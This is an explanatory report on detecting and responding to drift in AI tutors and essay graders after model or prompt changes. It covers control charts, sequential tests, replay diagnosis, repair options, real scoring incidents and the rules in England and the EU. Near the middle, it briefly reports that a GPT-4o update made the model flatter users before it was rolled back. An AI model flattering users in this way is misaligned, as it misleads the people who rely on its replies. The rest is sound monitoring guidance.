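$$\mu_0 \pm L\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2i}\right]}$$

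With $L = 2.938$, the upper limit in week 10 is 54.9. The weighted average reaches 55.1, which triggers an alarm three weeks into the change.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that point the same way. Each value first becomes a number of standard deviations from the mean, $y_i = (x_i - \mu_0)/\sigma$. The upward sum is

$$C_i^+ = \max(0,\; C_{i-1}^+ + y_i - k)$$

and a second sum with $-y_i$ in place of $y_i$ watches for falls. Subtracting $k$ each week pulls the sum back towards zero as long as nothing has changed. The chart gives an alarm when either sum exceeds a limit $h$, here 5. In week 8, for example, the sum is 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59. It passes 5 in week 12.

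Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting $k$ to half the shift one wants to detect. No other chart with the same false-alarm rate then detects a shift of that size faster on average. The series above uses $k = 0.5$, which suits a shift of one standard deviation.

A single series can't show which chart is best in general, so statisticians compare charts by their average run length, the average number of checks until an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change. If the tool hasn't changed and its values follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them fall outside three-standard-deviation limits, so the average run length is 1/0.0027, or about 370 checks. With weekly checks, that means one false alarm in about nine school years. The 5% test has an average run length of only 20 checks.

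| Real shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

With weekly checks, a Shewhart chart would take more than a school year on average to find a shift of one standard deviation. The other two would take about a term, which is still a long time for a class. Checking four times as many essays each week halves the standard deviation of the average, so the same shift becomes two standard deviations, which CUSUM finds in about four weeks.

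A CUSUM chart suits a small anchor set. In Sunkavalli's data, the typical run-to-run deviation of one score is 43 points on the 1,000-point scale, so the average of 20 essays has a standard deviation of about 10 points. A 19-point shift is about two standard deviations. A single paired test with 20 essays would usually miss it, but a CUSUM chart fed with 20 essays a week should detect it in about a month. Drawing a different 20 from a larger set each week keeps the result from depending on how the new model scores a few particular essays.

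A supplier could also make its CUSUM charts more sensitive after each prompt edit or change of model, and at the start of each term, by restarting the sums at half their limit instead of zero. The charts then find a shift of one standard deviation in 6.4 checks on average instead of 10.4, while the average run length with no shift falls only from 465 to 430.

All these figures assume that the supplier knows the tool's usual mean and standard deviation. In practice, the supplier estimates them from a limited baseline, and according to the textbook, the estimated standard deviation will be too small about half the time. This makes the limits too narrow and false alarms more frequent. In the textbook's example, with a baseline of 100 values, the EWMA limits have to be about 15% wider to give 90% confidence of the intended run length. A supplier with ten weeks of data should expect to widen them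 by more than that.

The right alarm limit depends on how much a tool's own scores vary, so it can't be copied from another tool. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that research on drift in machine learning often uses CUSUM but hardly discusses this variation. A public tracker, described in AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection*, switches on a related detector, Page–Hinkley, after ten days of daily medians. On 8 November 2026, none of its 75 detectors had raised an alarm. The models may all have been stable, or the detectors may not be sensitive enough to pick up small declines. The detectors respond only to sustained falls, so a grader that became too generous would need a separate detector for rises.

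### Why repeated looks invalidate an ordinary test

A 5% test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the tester decides beforehand when to test. Suppose a supplier plans to re-score 100 essays but tests the results after every ten and stops as soon as it sees a significant difference. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the overall rate rises to about 19%. If the supplier kept adding essays and testing indefinitely, it would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

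Dashboards that update continuously have this problem all the time. Li simulated the common practice of running a 5% test on the most recent anchor scores each time a new score arrives. On two datasets, this practice gave false alarms in 75% and 67% of runs in which nothing changed. On the first dataset, in 16 of 60 runs that did contain a change, it gave an alarm before the change happened. Someone who checked only whether the alarm went off might have counted these runs as successes.

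A sequential test allows any number of looks. One kind works like a series of fair bets. Suppose that each re-scored essay is equally likely to land above or below its usual score if the grader hasn't changed. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets on lower scores. The stake grows by 40% whenever an essay scores below its usual level and shrinks by 40% whenever it scores above it:

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 + 0.4\,s_i)$$

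where $s_i$ is 1 for a lower score and −1 for a higher one. With an unchanged grader, gains and losses balance on average. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 to one in 20, however often the tester looks. If the grader has become harsher and four essays in five now score lower, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 18 essays. To watch for leniency as well, the tester runs a second bet in the other direction and raises both limits to 40.

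Li's monitor uses bets of this kind, with stakes that adapt to the size of the differences. Its chance of a false alarm was guaranteed to be at most 10%, and the actual rate was about 3% on both datasets. The monitor detected the small change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in most runs. A Page–Hinkley detector with a similar false-alarm limit detected it in only 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other, and also needed 60 extra runs without a change to set its threshold.

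On the first dataset, the sequential monitor typically needed about 100 re-scored anchor essays to detect the replacement. At 20 essays a week, it would take about five weeks to detect a change that small.

A control chart with an average run length of 370 checks will eventually give a false alarm, while a sequential test limits the chance of ever giving one. However, the sequential test's running measure of evidence for drift can shrink during a long stable period, so a later change takes longer to detect. A supplier can restart the test each term, but a 5% false-alarm limit in each of three terms allows up to a 15% chance of a false alarm over the year. For a fixed weekly check, a control chart is simpler and usually good enough. Sequential tests are more useful when results arrive continuously or when staff want to check the dashboard at any time.

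### An example calendar

The calendar below is an untested example. It assumes a supplier whose product tutors and grades about 2,000 students over a 40-week school year with three terms. Li paid about 0.16 cents for a strong judge model to rate a text of roughly 600 tokens. At that price, rating a tutoring conversation eight times as long would cost about a cent, and the table assumes the same cost for scoring an essay.

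| When | Check and sample | Alarm rule | Requests per year | Staff hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Endpoint probe: five short questions, 50 times each | 0.1% level, then a second sample | $13 | 0 |
| Weekly in term | Judge model rates 200 live conversations on four measures; a person reads ten of them | Shewhart and CUSUM charts | $80 | 20 |
| Each term | Grader re-scores 100 anchor essays; two people score 20 replacement essays a year | Paired test at the 1% level, then a second sample | $3 | 4 |
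| After an event, about five times a year | Old and new versions each score the anchor essays and answer 60 stored conversations | Paired tests at the 1% level | $20 | 20 |
| Yearly | Comparison of four tools: 30 scripts, three runs each | Differences that the testers set beforehand | – | 54 |
| As needed | Following up about one false alarm a year | – | – | 6 |

The requests cost about $116 a year. The 104 hours of staff time cost $4,160 at $40 an hour, so cheaper models would hardly change the total. Scoring the first 100 anchor essays would add 20 hours in the first year. If the endpoint returns log-probabilities, hourly checks costing 14 cents a year could replace the daily probe.

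The weekly sample is the least sensitive part of the monitoring. If the tutor gives away the answer in 10% of conversations and the judge model makes as many mistakes as Khan Academy's, the observed rate will average 9.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. That puts the upper Shewhart limit at about 16%. The true rate would have to nearly double, to 19%, for the average observed rate to reach that limit. The CUSUM chart would take about ten weeks to detect a three-point rise in the true rate. Daily sampling would reveal sudden failures sooner, but Udeshi and colleagues report that even Khan Academy's measures take one to two weeks to respond in live experiments.

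The supplier should also standardise the weekly results for the mix of students and tasks before charting them.

A term is a long time to wait for the anchor results, but the schedule in the table is based on how long people need to review the essays and their scores. The requests cost almost nothing. Re-scoring 20 of the essays every week would add about $8 a year and could catch a moderate shift in grading within a month. Sunkavalli recommends re-scoring "on a schedule" but did not test any particular interval.

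A school without access to an endpoint could manage a much smaller version. A teacher could submit 20 anchor essays through the tool's web page at the start of each term, before exams and after any notice from the supplier. Each round would take about an hour, or about five hours a year in total, and this would be enough to catch large shifts in severity.

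## Finding the cause, responding, and who must do it

A change in the scores of re-scored essays points to the grader, because the essays are fixed. A rise in a tutor's answer-giveaway rate is harder to explain, because it could come from a new model, an edited prompt, different students or a change in the judge model. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, a supplier can go back to an earlier model if the new one caused the rise, but it can't reverse a change in the students.

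### The order of diagnosis

Repeating the check on a fresh sample takes the least work, so it makes sense to do that first. Most alarms in an ordinary week may be false, and many investigations will end at this step.

If the second sample confirms the change, the supplier can estimate when it began and read the change logs for that period. For weekly values $x_i$ with a usual mean $\mu_0$, a standard method calculates the following for every possible starting week $t$ up to the latest week $n$:

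$$\frac{\left(\sum_{i=t}^{n}(x_i-\mu_0)\right)^2}{n-t+1}$$

The week with the highest value is the best guess for when the change began. In the simulated series used earlier for the control charts, the CUSUM chart raised its alarm in week 12, but the highest value, 344, is in week 8, when the change did begin. Week 7 and week 2 also have high values, 323 and 296, so the supplier should read the logs for several weeks on either side of the best guess.

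The relevant records are the supplier's own log of edits, the provider's changelog and status page, the endpoint probe's results and the school calendar. An entry that matches the date of the drift is only a possible cause, because several changes can overlap, as Anthropic's three faults did in 2025. The model could still be the cause even if no change is recorded, since providers can change their serving software without notice.

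Next, the supplier should re-test the judge model on its human-labelled conversations and correct for any shift. This must happen before a replay, because the replay relies on the same judge. The supplier should also standardise the rate for the mix of students and tasks. If the rise remains, a replay can help show whether it comes from a change in the model or in the messages.

### Replaying old and new messages

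The supplier draws one random sample of conversations from before the change and another from after it. It cuts each conversation off just before a randomly chosen tutor reply and has both the old and the new model write that reply. The system prompt, settings, added documents and judge model stay the same throughout. Suppose the replies reveal the answer at these rates:

| | Old model | New model |
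|---|---|---|
| Old messages | 8% | 12% |
| New messages | 10% | 15% |

The total rise is 7 percentage points. Changing only the model adds 4 points (12 − 8), and changing only the messages adds 2 (10 − 8). The remaining point comes from the combination:

$$15 - 12 - 10 + 8 = 1$$

The combination is positive because the new model gives in more readily to the way students now ask. The students may have found a wording that works on the new model but not on the old one.

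These figures use the autumn as their baseline. A supplier deciding whether to restore the old model should instead compare the two models on the new messages, because students will keep sending those. On those messages, restoring the old model would lower the rate by 5 points, to 10% rather than back to 8%.

Small samples make the split very uncertain. With 500 conversations of each kind, the 4 points attributed to the model have a margin of error of about 3.7 points, and the 1 point attributed to the combination has a margin of about 5.5. The true margins are probably somewhat smaller, because both models answer the same messages. A supplier of ordinary size can therefore hope to learn whether the model is the main cause, but not how much the combination adds.

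If the supplier also edited the system prompt, it has to run both prompts with both models and both sets of messages, which makes eight groups instead of four. The same design works for grading. In the earlier example of a class whose average fell by 93 points, the new grader lowered the average by 133 and the students' better essays raised it by 40.

A replay requires the old model, which may no longer be available. A supplier that uses GPT-4.1 can run a replay only until 14 January 2027. After that, if it has stored a random sample of the old model's replies, it still has the 8% and can measure the 12% and the 15%, but not the 10%. It would know that the model alone added 4 points, but it could not divide the other 3 between the messages and the combination.

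A replay also has to stop after one reply, because the student's stored follow-up message answers a reply that the other model never wrote. Like Khan Academy's offline tests, it cannot show what students would have done next.

The messages also depend on the model. If students discover that the new model reveals the answer on the third request, more of them will ask three times, and the replay would then count part of the model's effect under "messages". The earlier tutor replies in each stored conversation cause a similar problem, because the new conversations contain replies by the new model. If those replies include two generous hints, the tutor has less left to withhold in its next reply.

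### Control models and held-back traffic

A supplier can prepare for the loss of the old model by keeping a control, a model that it knows has not changed. An open-weight model is suitable because the supplier can run it itself, with the same software each time. Every week, the control writes replies to a sample of that week's student messages. Students never see these replies.

Suppose the control gives away the answer in 20% of its replies to the autumn messages and 22% of its replies to the spring ones. The control model hasn't changed, and the supplier has already checked the judge, so the 2-point rise comes from the messages. If the change in messages raised the tutor's rate by the same amount, the new model accounts for the other 5 points of the tutor's rise, including any effect that occurs only when the new model is combined with the spring messages.

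That condition may not hold, because a trick that works on one model may fail on another. A control that behaves much like the tutor is safer than one that gives away nearly every answer. The same approach helps with grading. If an unchanged open-weight grader also gives the spring essays lower scores, the essays have probably become weaker.

Another option is to hold back some traffic by leaving a small, randomly chosen share of conversations on the old version after a switch. This in effect extends a live experiment for as long as the old version is available. Because it involves real students, it can show whether they find new ways around the tutor in the following months.

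Keeping only a small share of conversations on the old version makes the comparison less precise. Suppose a tutor has 20,000 conversations a month, and the old version gives away the answer in 10% of its conversations and the new version in 15%. Keeping 5% of conversations on the old version gives a margin of error of about 1.9 points on the difference, compared with 0.9 for an even split. Either margin is small enough to detect the 5-point difference. With only 2,000 conversations a month, the 5% share would be 100 conversations and the margin about 6 points, which is too wide to be useful.

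Holding back traffic gives one group of students the worse version, so the supplier should set an end date and stop early if the difference is large. Scoring classmates' essays with two different versions of a grader would be unfair. Instead, the supplier can have the old version also score a sample of essays and compare the results without showing them to anyone.

Even a careful investigation may not find the cause. New York state officials investigated a sharp fall in reading scores for grades 3 to 5 and found no errors in calculation or process, but they could not identify a specific cause (Zimmer, 2026, *New York finds no errors in steep reading score drops*). A supplier in the same position should not wait for an explanation before protecting students. For example, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o within days of the update that made it flatter users, and published its full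 account afterwards.

### Repairs and their costs

| Response | What it can repair | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to the old version | Future replies and scores | Loses the new version's improvements; ends when the provider retires the old one |
| Adjust the prompt | Behaviour that the new model can still show | Needs the same testing as a new model |
| Re-equate scores | The overall level of scores, past and future | Needs anchor essays; does not change how essays rank |
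| Regrade | Individual scores already issued | Many hours of reading |
| Tell teachers | Decisions that they have not yet made | Some loss of trust if the alarm was false |

A rollback is usually the fastest repair, but a school that uses ChatGPT directly cannot do it, and neither can a supplier whose provider has redirected the endpoint to a new model. It is also mostly a temporary fix, because a supplier that returns to a model due to be retired in two months still has to make the new one work.

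Adjusting the prompt can fix one behaviour and disturb another. For example, Khan Academy's edit to the Math Agent reduced how often the agent gave away answers, but it also reduced cognitive engagement. A supplier should test the new prompt on conversations that were not used to write it.

Re-equating costs little and is enough if teachers use the scores only to follow a class's average, but not if individual students have already failed. Reading 2,000 essays at six minutes each would take 200 hours and cost $8,000 at $40 an hour.

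A supplier can reduce this by reading only the essays whose result might change. Suppose a grader has become 133 points stricter, its scores now average 411 with a standard deviation of 130, and the pass mark is 600. If the scores are normally distributed, about a quarter of them are in the 133 points below the pass mark. Reading those essays would take about 52 hours. A wider band would be safer because the shift varies from essay to essay.

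In Texas, regrading depends on requests. The state has used an automated engine to score written answers on its STAAR tests since December 2023, and people review about a quarter of the scores. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that requests to rescore reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026, human scorers raised more than 13,300 scores, or about one for every five requests.

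The engine had scored 58% of the answers behind these corrections, and people had scored the other 42%. That does not show that the engine is worse, since it scores most answers. Districts also ask about the results that look too low, so some scores would rise when rescored even under an unchanged standard, as with anchor essays chosen by their first scores.

The director of a school accountability centre attributed the increase in requests mainly to greater awareness. Students whose districts do not know about the process may therefore keep a wrong score. A supplier that has found a fault should regrade all the affected work without waiting for complaints. Texas officials say scoring every essay by hand would need four to five times as many scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year.

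Corrections also have to reach everything calculated from the scores. After a separate review in Texas, nine schools and five districts received higher official ratings, The Texas Tribune reported. The state said its automated engine had scored none of the answers involved, but a machine's scoring error would affect ratings in the same way.

Telling teachers about a shift takes little effort and should not wait until the diagnosis is finished. A useful notice includes the dates, the classes affected, the direction and rough size of the shift, and advice on whether to stop using the scores for now.

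### The Massachusetts essays

In 2025, automated scoring gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of the 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts state tests (MCAS). The state's education department blamed a temporary technical issue but did not explain it further, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report. The scoring system learns from essays scored by people and may not be a language model, but any automated grader could have the same kind of fault.

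The state sends preliminary results to districts every year and gives them time to report discrepancies. In mid-July, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some students' scores did not match their essays. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, read three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

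The district told the state, and the testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The state also had another look at the distribution of scores in randomly selected batches. It says that the issue was resolved in early August, before families normally receive full reports in the fall. (The state described the damage as one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district.)

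The state already had people check some of the scores. According to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2025), people give a second score to 10% of the essays in grades 3 to 8 and to every essay in grade 10. If the misscored essays all came from the lower grades and were spread evenly, people should have read about 140 of them. It is not known whether the fault was active at the time, or whether anyone flagged the differences in scores.

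Even if the checkers read all 140, an average could easily have hidden them, because only about one essay in 540 was wrong and that would hardly move a mean or a kappa. An anchor set would not have helped much either. At that fault rate, a set of 100 essays would have an 83% chance of including no errors. To catch faults like this one, a supplier has to look for individual essays with large scoring gaps, such as a 0 from the machine and a 6 from a person, and have someone read every one.

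The discrepancy period worked because a teacher who knew the students could compare scores with essays before the results became final. A school can easily do the same by treating a grader's marks as provisional for a week or two.

### England's standards

England's rules on changes to AI tools are mostly guidance. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards, mainly for suppliers, and was last updated on 19 January 2026. Suppliers should "sufficiently test new versions or models of the product" for safety before release, and the product should consistently perform as intended. Some standards depend on companies further up the supply chain, such as the model's provider, but the supplier that works with the school is responsible for making sure those standards are met.

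The document does not define sufficient testing or specify how often to repeat it. The standards also fit planned updates much better than silent ones, because a supplier cannot test before release if its provider changes the model without notice.

The government's expectations are more specific about tutoring. By default, a product for learners should start with hints and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should avoid flattery and keep its filters effective throughout a conversation. If the giveaway rate rises after a model change, the product has therefore moved away from these expectations, and the supplier cannot dismiss the rise as a matter of taste.

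Suppliers of these products should also log students' messages and the tool's replies. They should report to teachers how often students ask the tool to do their thinking for them and how often it does. A school that receives these reports already has something close to a giveaway rate, though it would need to know when the supplier changed how it counts.

Graders get less attention. The department lists automated marking as a use, but the section on monitoring is for products that learners use directly and does not name marking as one of their uses. The testing standards do cover tools for teachers.

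Under the standards on privacy and copyright, a supplier should not store students' work for commercial purposes, including product improvement, without permission. It is unclear whether replaying logged messages to diagnose a fault counts as product improvement. A supplier that wants to replay them should ask for permission when a school signs up, because last year's students would be hard to reach after an alarm.

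The department presents the standards as expectations, and the minister Olivia Bailey used the same word in a written answer to Parliament in April 2026 (Bailey (2026), in *Primary Education*). Schools have a firmer duty under the statutory safeguarding guidance that took effect on 1 September 2026. According to SWGfL's summary, *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026*, schools must review their filtering and monitoring at least once every academic year and keep records of their checks. A member of the senior leadership team must carry out the review, with support from safeguarding and IT staff.

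In the guidance, "monitoring" means watching for harmful content and risky behaviour online, rather than for drift. The guidance refers schools to the AI product standards for how this applies to AI tools. A school could fully meet the duty even if its grader became 133 points stricter.

The Department for Education is consulting on a certification scheme for the safety of education technology and AI products. According to Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, the department would run the scheme itself, and taking part could become a legal requirement if too few suppliers volunteer. The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten education platforms, told Parliament that existing approaches rely on documents and do not test whether systems operate safely in real conditions. It wants independent audits of how systems behave. For drift, the important question is whether a product must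 be recertified after its model changes, because a certificate issued in March is weak evidence about a model introduced in May.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its main rules for education do not apply yet. In the Act, the "provider" is usually the supplier of the educational tool, and the "deployer" is the school or other body that uses it.

The Act's Annex III lists four educational uses as high-risk:

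- deciding on admission or assigning people to schools and courses
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can access
- detecting forbidden behaviour during tests

A grader whose scores count towards a student's results clearly falls in this category. A tutor that only answers questions probably does not, but one that assesses students and chooses their next lesson probably does. An exception covers systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do only a narrow preparatory task, but it never applies to systems that profile people. The European Commission published draft guidelines on these classifications in May 2026, and the final version is due by August 2027.

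Suppliers of high-risk systems must keep them suitably accurate throughout their life. They must also follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the systems perform after release, and correct any system that no longer complies. The Act does not prescribe particular measures or intervals, so re-scoring an anchor set each term could form part of the plan.

Schools must also follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think that it poses a risk, they must inform the supplier and the authorities and stop using it. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is shorter than a school year, so a school that keeps only the minimum may have no autumn messages left to replay in June. Schools must also tell students when such a system helps to make decisions about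 them.

The AI Omnibus, an amendment published on 24 July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk rules for education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The original Act required the Commission to set a template for suppliers' plans to monitor their systems after release. The amendment instead requires it to publish guidance on those plans by 2 September 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Suppliers will have more freedom in how they monitor, but only three months between that deadline and the start of the rules. Schools may also find it harder to compare plans that follow no common format.

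According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm summary, the requirements cover a system placed on the market before 2 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which probably include tools for many state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

A substantial modification is a change that the supplier did not plan for in its original assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. Fixing a typo in a prompt would not qualify, but turning a practice tool into one that sets final grades would.

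Replacing the model is a harder case. If the supplier's assessment describes how it will replace models, with tests and limits for each replacement, a change within those limits should not count. An unplanned replacement that shifts scores by 133 points could well count, because it affects accuracy. The answer is least clear for older tools, which may never have had an assessment that could plan for replacements. The question will come up often, because most suppliers rent models from providers that retire them, and few tools on the market in 2027 will still run on the same model in 2029.

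A school can take on a supplier's duties without meaning to. Under the Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives a general-purpose system a high-risk use, legally becomes its provider. From December 2027, this could apply to a school that sets up an ordinary chatbot to award final grades.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires or recommends about changes |
|---|---|---|
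| England's product safety standards | Guidance for suppliers | Testing new versions before release; logs; reports to teachers |
| England's safeguarding guidance | Statutory, for schools | A yearly, recorded review of filtering and monitoring |
| England's certification scheme | Proposal | Not yet settled |
| EU AI Act, high-risk education uses | Law, but applies from 2 December 2027 | Monitoring by suppliers and schools; correction of faults |
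| EU guidance on monitoring plans | Due by 2 September 2027 | Advice on what a plan should contain |

### What a school can ask for in a contract

None of these rules gives a school a clear right to hear that its tutor's model is about to change. A contract can. A school, or more realistically a district or group of schools with more bargaining power, could ask the supplier to:

- name the model, the version and the company that hosts it, and say whether the name is an alias
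- pass on any retirement notice within a few working days, and report unannounced changes as soon as it detects them
- make no avoidable changes to models or prompts in the weeks before exams
- share test results before each planned switch, including the average shift on an anchor set and the giveaway rate under both versions, with margins of error
- keep a dated log of changes to the model, the prompt, the filters and the judge model
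- allow the school to re-submit its own essays and test messages, and to publish the results
- store enough messages and replies for a replay, for an agreed period and with the necessary permissions
- tell teachers within a set number of days when it confirms a fault, and regrade affected work at its own expense
- return to the previous version on request, as long as the provider still offers it

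A supplier cannot promise more notice than it receives. But it can avoid building a school product on preview models, which have the shortest notice periods, and a contract can require this. Suppliers will probably resist the regrading clause most, because its cost is hard to predict. The clause may be easier to agree on if it caps the number of essays or covers only work near a pass mark.
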